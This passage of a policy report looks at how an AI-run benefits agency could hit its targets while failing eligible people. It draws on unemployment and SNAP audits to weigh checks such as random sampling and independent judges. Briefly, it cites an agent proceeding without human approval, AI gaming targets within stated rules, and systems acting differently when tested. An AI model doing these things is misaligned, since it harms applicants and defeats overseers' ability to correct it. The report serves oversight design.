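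Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured software releases and downloads, which are closer to outcomes than coding activity is. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. With a 180 percent increase, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

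That result could occur without anyone gaming the metric. Writing code may have stopped being the slowest step, leaving people to spend their time reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. Both figures would be accurate, but an agency that reported the 180 percent would give Congress a very different impression from one that reported the 30 percent.

### How much government work AI does

Official figures show that governments use AI for many separate tasks, but this is still far from AI making most of an agency's operating decisions. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (July 2025), GAO found that 11 large agencies listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. These lists don't show what share of an agency's decisions AI makes, because they count projects. A tool that summarizes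 documents for one office counts the same as one that helps decide thousands of claims.

The automation figures for Social Security's telephone calls and Australia's health claims come closer to measuring AI, but neither is a good measure, because a recorded message or a fixed payment formula also counts as automation.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025) told agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems before using them, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. These requirements apply to decisions that significantly affect people's rights, benefits or safety, so they would cover the benefits agency in the earlier example. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can waive requirements.

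### What separates a test from an agency

An agency's work lasts much longer than any of these experiments. Li and colleagues stopped each run after 50 steps, and OpenAI's simulation sampled only one new turn in each conversation. A benefits system would make decisions for years, and its procedures would build on earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that visible scores become less reliable as projects grow, though software projects are only roughly comparable to casework.

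Most of the experiments also have no people working alongside the AI system. In an agency, a caseworker or supervisor might notice that 25 patients' lab results had changed overnight, and the system could ask someone before acting. But asking helps only if a person answers, and in the UK institute's exercises, Astra often asked for permission and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

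Law could restrain an agency more than a few sentences of instructions restrain an AI agent in a test. People can usually appeal when an agency refuses them a benefit, and courts can order the agency to change its methods. These remedies protect people who receive a wrong decision better than people who give up before receiving one.

Most of the tests set one target against one rule, while a department pursues dozens of goals. Multiple goals can make gaming harder, but they also give the system more room to choose which goal to favor, and no benchmark described here measures how it would choose.

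The largest difference is that the tests usually state the rule the agent must not break. In the invented benefits agency, no rule required the system to call applicants whose files lacked a document. A model could finish all 40 of Li and colleagues' tasks without breaking a rule and still close those 25,000 files.

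## Checks that could reveal drift behind good results

The invented benefits agency was failing many of the people Congress meant it to help, but someone would need evidence unaffected by its five targets to notice. Auditors and researchers can get such evidence in several ways, most of which the federal government has tried on programs run by people, with mixed results.

### Random case audits

In a random case audit, an auditor picks some of an agency's cases at random, reinvestigates each one, and compares the agency's decision with the one the law required. This can catch errors that nobody has complained about, whatever targets the agency has chosen.

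If a share p of all decisions is wrong, each case an auditor examines has a 1 − p chance of being right. The auditor finds no errors only if all n cases examined are right, so the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, an auditor who examines 150 cases will find at least one error about 95 percent of the time, because 0.98^150 is about 0.05. The total number of decisions hardly affects this chance, as long as it is far larger than the sample.

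| Share of decisions that are wrong | 50 cases | 150 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 53% | 92% |
| 2% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A single error is little evidence of drift, since every agency makes some. To detect drift, auditors have to estimate how the error rate changes, which takes more cases than finding one error. In 150 cases, they would expect three errors at a rate of 2 percent and six at 4 percent. But at 4 percent they would still find three or fewer about one time in seven, so they could easily miss a doubling of the rate in a single year.

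The workload is modest for a large program. If an investigator needs a day and a half per case, one person can complete 150 cases in about a year.

The list auditors draw cases from matters more than the number they draw. A sample of 150 from the benefits agency's 60,000 completed applications would include about five wrong refusals, but none of the 25,000 files that the system closed as incomplete. If the auditors drew from all 85,000 applications that people started, about 44 of the 150 would be closed files, and the problem would be obvious. Neither sample would include the 15,000 eligible people who never applied.

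### What the unemployment audits found

State agencies run audits like this on unemployment insurance. According to the Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, investigators have sampled payments since 1988 and denied claims since August 2001. Each year, each state samples 360 to 480 payments and 150 denials of each of three types. Monetary denials are for workers who had not earned enough to qualify, separation denials concern how the worker lost the job, and nonseparation denials cover other reasons, such as not looking for work.

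O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, a brief for a group that advocates for workers, reports that these audits found 11 percent of monetary denials were wrong in 2023. That is about 161,000 errors among an estimated 1.43 million denials, though states had already corrected some of them. In Georgia the rate was 35 percent. That figure rests on 146 cases and could be off by about 8 percentage points either way, but it is clearly far above the national rate. The audit also helped locate the problem, since incorrect wage figures accounted for 98 percent of the errors in Georgia's monetary denials.

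The unemployment audits have two weaknesses that would matter in an AI-run agency. Investigators exclude denied claims that the worker has withdrawn, so they don't study some of the people who gave up. They also often reach a conclusion without hearing from the worker. In the 2024 audits, they did not interview the worker in 41 to 56 percent of denied cases, depending on the type of denial, compared with 19 percent of paid cases. They can still use employers' records, but a worker may know something that no record shows.

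### Independent samplers and judges

The detection formula assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If the auditor recognizes only a share d of them, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n. Suppose an agency has a copy of its own AI system judge the 150 cases, and the copy repeats the original's reasoning so often that it detects only one error in ten. The chance of finding at least one error falls from 95 percent to 26 percent. If the agency also chooses the cases, it can leave out the kinds it handles worst, and the formula no longer applies.

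The food assistance program SNAP shows how a measure can become unreliable when the people producing it have a stake in the result. States review a random sample of their own SNAP cases, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews some of those again. USDA has used the resulting error rate to award bonuses to accurate states and penalize inaccurate ones. In 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that all eight states it visited had used private consultants or review committees to explain away errors that their reviewers had found. The reported national error rate had fallen to a record low of 3.2 percent in fiscal 2013, but the office testified to Congress that "confidence cannot be placed" in the figure.

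SNAP's managers objected that the auditors had examined less than 2 percent of the relevant cases and ignored other reasons for the decline. The auditors replied that they had chosen the cases at random and that the sharp drops generally came after states hired consultants. They recommended that USDA consider having federal staff or a third party do all the reviews.

For fiscal 2025, USDA (2026) reported an error rate of 10.62 percent. Because earlier audits were biased, it is still hard to tell how much of the rise since 2013 came from worse decisions and how much from more honest counting.

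The unemployment system's written rules contain stronger safeguards. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization* (1987) requires each state's audit unit to be independent of any unit whose work it checks. The wider regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Control in the Federal-State Unemployment Insurance System*, also rule out incentives or sanctions based on specific error rates. States therefore have less reason to hide errors, but also less reason to fix them. State agencies still draw their own samples, according to the Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, so the checks are not fully independent.

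An AI-run agency would need a similar separation between the system that runs the program and the one that measures its performance. The measuring system should come from a different supplier, contact applicants itself, and use original documents instead of the first system's summaries. Managers should not use its results to choose among versions of the first system, because that would favor versions that score well on the audit even if they don't run the program better. Two AI systems trained on similar material may still make the same mistakes, so people should judge at least some of the cases. AI systems may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which is a reason to sample decisions from ordinary work instead of submitting invented applications.

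### When only some errors carry a penalty

SNAP is now a real case similar to the invented benefits agency. Under a 2025 law, states will pay part of the cost of benefits for the first time, according to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026). Starting in October 2027, most states with error rates of 6 percent or more will pay 5 to 15 percent of the cost. The error rate counts overpayments and underpayments, but not eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away.

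USDA audits those decisions separately. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that states made an error in 44.5 percent of the cases in which they denied, ended or suspended benefits in fiscal 2023. Many of these errors were faulty or late notices. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17 percent of cases. States face no comparable penalty for these errors.

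Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, say that some states have tried to lower their payment error rates partly by making it harder for eligible families to get help. Both work for a think tank that opposes the law behind the cost shift. They also report that participation has fallen by more than 4.5 million people. But the same law cut the program in other ways, so the drop doesn't show how many eligible people states have wrongly turned away. A rise in the error rate for denials would be better evidence of wrongful denials, and USDA can already detect such a rise.

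### Indicators chosen after the fact

An agency can't easily aim at a measure it doesn't know about. After studying the English health targets, Bevan and Hood proposed making them transparent "in process and in retrospect but not in real time". The public would know how inspectors choose measures and would see the results afterwards, but hospitals wouldn't know in advance which measures would count. Similarly, drivers may know where a speed camera stands without knowing whether it is on.

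The Act requires agencies to publish their goals in advance, so hidden indicators would have to supplement the performance plan. Suppose an inspector general lists 40 aspects of the benefits agency's work and draws five at random after each year ends. If the agency neglects one aspect, the inspector has a 12.5 percent chance of drawing it in any year and a 41 percent chance of drawing it at least once in four years. If the agency neglects four, the chance of drawing at least one of them in a single year is 43 percent, so this method is better at catching broad neglect than a single omission.

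The inspector would need data on all 40 aspects, which could be expensive if people had to collect them. An agency could also fairly object to being punished for missing a goal nobody had announced, so the results are better used to start an inquiry. And a lottery can't help if none of the 40 aspects covers people who never complete an application.

Bevan and Hood illustrate the value of secrecy with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of his patients. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him in 1988. But they argue that if he had known the alarm threshold, he would probably have kept his count of deaths below it.

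They also wanted unannounced visits. Researchers had found that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely left without a useful tip from staff. An AI-run agency would have fewer employees to offer tips, so inspectors would have to talk to applicants instead.

England did not adopt these proposals at the time. Bevan and Hood wrote in 2006 that it was moving toward self-assessment, readily available data and fewer visits.

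### Fixed definitions and old series

When an agency changes a measure, it can report results under both the old and new versions for several years. Readers can then tell whether performance changed or only the definition. Reporting both would have revealed the effect of the IRS moving its installment line out of its main group of telephone lines.

The SNAP error rate had a similar break. In January 2012 USDA began counting only errors of more than $50, up from $25. A $40 overpayment would have raised a state's error rate in 2011 but not in 2012, so the rate could fall without any state becoming more accurate. The inspector general's office listed this change among the policies that contributed to the decline.

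Keeping an old series is usually cheap if the agency still collects the data, and an AI system could calculate both versions in moments. It costs more when the old figure needs its own survey. Agencies may have good reasons to abandon a bad measure, and a report crowded with obsolete figures is harder to read. A sensible compromise would require agencies to publish the old and new figures together for several years for any measure they have used as a headline goal. Auditors of performance statements, like those in Australia, could check that the agency had kept to the old definition.

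A long series of annual figures can reveal a decline too slow to show in any one year. According to the Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025), the share of separation denials that were wrong rose from 7.6 percent in 2002 to 12.4 percent in 2022. That increase, about a quarter of a percentage point a year, would be too small to detect from one year to the next in any state's sample of 150.

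### Data from outside the agency

Appeals and complaints come from people with a reason to look for mistakes. If judges overturn a growing share of an agency's refusals, its decisions may be getting worse, even if its own accuracy figure is still 99 percent. These data are easy to get because appeals offices already record them. But people can appeal only if they receive a decision, and those who complain may differ a lot from those who don't. An agency can also reduce complaints by making it harder to complain.

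Surveys can reach people whom the agency never served. If researchers interviewed a random sample of 1,000 newly eligible people, they could estimate the share receiving the payment to within about 3 percentage points, which would be precise enough to detect the benefits agency's fall from 72 to 58 percent. Newly eligible people are hard to survey, however, because only a small part of the population becomes eligible each year, and someone too ill to finish an application may not answer a survey either. Tax and hospital records can help, but linking them raises privacy concerns.

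Outside data are useful only if someone keeps collecting them, which has become less certain. In *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, Heckman (2026) reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau had lost expertise that would take time to replace. In Federal News Network's *The systems used to measure how well research investments are working* (2026), Denice Ross, a former US chief data scientist, said that questions about race and ethnicity were disappearing from surveys. Without those questions, researchers can't tell whether a program has stopped reaching a particular group.

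*Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data*, from CBPP, the think tank where Bergh and Rosenbaum work, goes further and argues that the administration is undermining the government's ability to assess the effects of its own cuts to food assistance and health coverage. Whatever the motive, an administration can weaken this check without interfering with the agency that the check would expose.

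### Program evaluation

A performance report shows what happened to the people a program served, but not what would have happened to them without it. Evaluators can estimate that through a program evaluation. The most reliable method is to choose by lottery who gets a place in the program, then compare the people who got one with those who didn't.

Suppose the invented job-training program has twice as many applicants as places. Six months after the course, 70 percent of the trainees have jobs, compared with 62 percent of the applicants who lost the lottery, so the program raised employment by about 8 percentage points. Then suppose managers start favoring applicants with recent work experience when deciding who enters the lottery. The trainees' employment rate rises to 80 percent, but the comparison group's rises to 78, so the program adds only 2 points. The performance report would show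 a 10-point improvement even though, according to the evaluation, the program had lost three-quarters of its effect.

An evaluation can therefore reveal that a program selected easy cases, which checking the accuracy of the 80 percent figure would not. With 1,000 people in each group, the estimate would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. But results can take years, and some programs can't hold a lottery because everyone who qualifies has a right to the benefit.

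Even then, an agency can vary how it delivers the benefit. The benefits agency could randomly assign applicants with missing documents to get either a telephone call or two text messages, then count how many in each group receive the payment. It already tests thousands of small changes, so this would add little cost. It would only have to judge the test by whether eligible people receive the payment instead of by its five targets.

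### The Evidence Act and its condition in 2026

The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act), which became law in January 2019, requires each large agency to have a learning agenda, a list of the questions it needs to answer about its work, and to assess its capacity to answer them. Each must also have an evaluation policy, an open data plan, and officials in charge of data, evaluation and statistics. The act does not require agencies to evaluate any particular program.

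Agencies should use this evidence in their annual strategic reviews. If the evidence is too thin to judge progress, OMB tells the agency to consult OMB on next steps, which could include a new evaluation. The agency and OMB, which cleared the agency's goals, therefore decide together whether anyone studies those goals more closely.

Compliance with the Evidence Act is poor. Hart, Stefanik and colleagues (2026), in *State of the Evidence Act in 2026*, a brief for the nonprofit Data Foundation, checked 24 large agencies against five criteria in October 2026. No agency met all five, and only 59 of the 120 checks met the standard. Ten agencies had a current learning agenda or evidence plan, and eight had a current capacity assessment. Twelve of the 72 required posts for officials were vacant. The criteria cover paperwork and appointments, so an agency could meet them all and still produce weak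 evaluations.

Fewer people are also available to do the work. Hart (2026), in *The Federal Evidence Workforce Since the Evidence Act Became Law*, counted federal employees in 97 occupations that could help produce or use evidence. Their number fell 16.6 percent between January 2025 and August 2026, compared with 12.1 percent for the whole civilian workforce. Hart could not count evaluators separately, because the public data don't identify them.

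Individual offices lost far more staff. According to LS (2026), in *The System for Using Evidence to Improve Federal Programs Has Been Gutted*, the Education Department's research arm lost 90 percent of its staff and the health secretary's research office lost an estimated 60 percent. LS, who led a research office for anti-poverty programs, describes officials withdrawing permission to publish reports, manipulating findings and canceling projects for political reasons. This is one insider's account, and LS does not name the projects. LS also accepts some criticism of the old system, including that many researchers acted as if publishing a report was enough to get it used.

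Two other cases show how vulnerable evaluators are to political influence and cuts. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency replaced its independent research office with a unit inside the administrator's own office, and an official has since said that the administration's priorities influence its research (Graham, 2026, *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). *Rehired researchers, restored contracts* (Newhouse, December 2026) describes a GAO report on the Education Department's research arm, where rushed cuts led the department to rehire researchers and restore contracts at considerable expense.

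Elected leaders can legitimately give an agency some direction on research, since they answer to voters for how it spends its research money. The danger is that they can also stop a study because they expect to dislike the answer. LS found that the wording of statutes made a large difference, since research that an agency "shall" do by law often continued, while research that it "may" do often ended.

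### Which checks work without legislators' attention

Congress has to authorize and fund most of these checks, but some can continue for years without any legislator reading the results.

| Check | Without legislators' attention | Where it still needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Random case audits | Continue if a rule requires them; managers can fix the faults they find | When managers ignore the findings |
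| Appeals | Correct individual decisions | When the same error keeps recurring |
| Old series | Continue if the law requires an overlap | When an agency drops a series anyway |
| Statistical surveys | Come out on a fixed schedule | When an administration cuts staff or questions |
| Undisclosed indicators | Have little effect beyond the threat of exposure | To follow up the results |
| Program evaluation | Often continues if mandatory, and often ends if optional | To require it, fund it and act on it |

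Random case audits with a fixed legal mandate depend less on attention than the other checks do. In December 2025 the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gave states instructions for completing that year's samples of paid and denied claims, much as in earlier years. But wrongful separation denials rose by more than half over the two decades, even though the audits were running throughout. The trend was visible in the published figures, and no state faced a sanction for its error rate.
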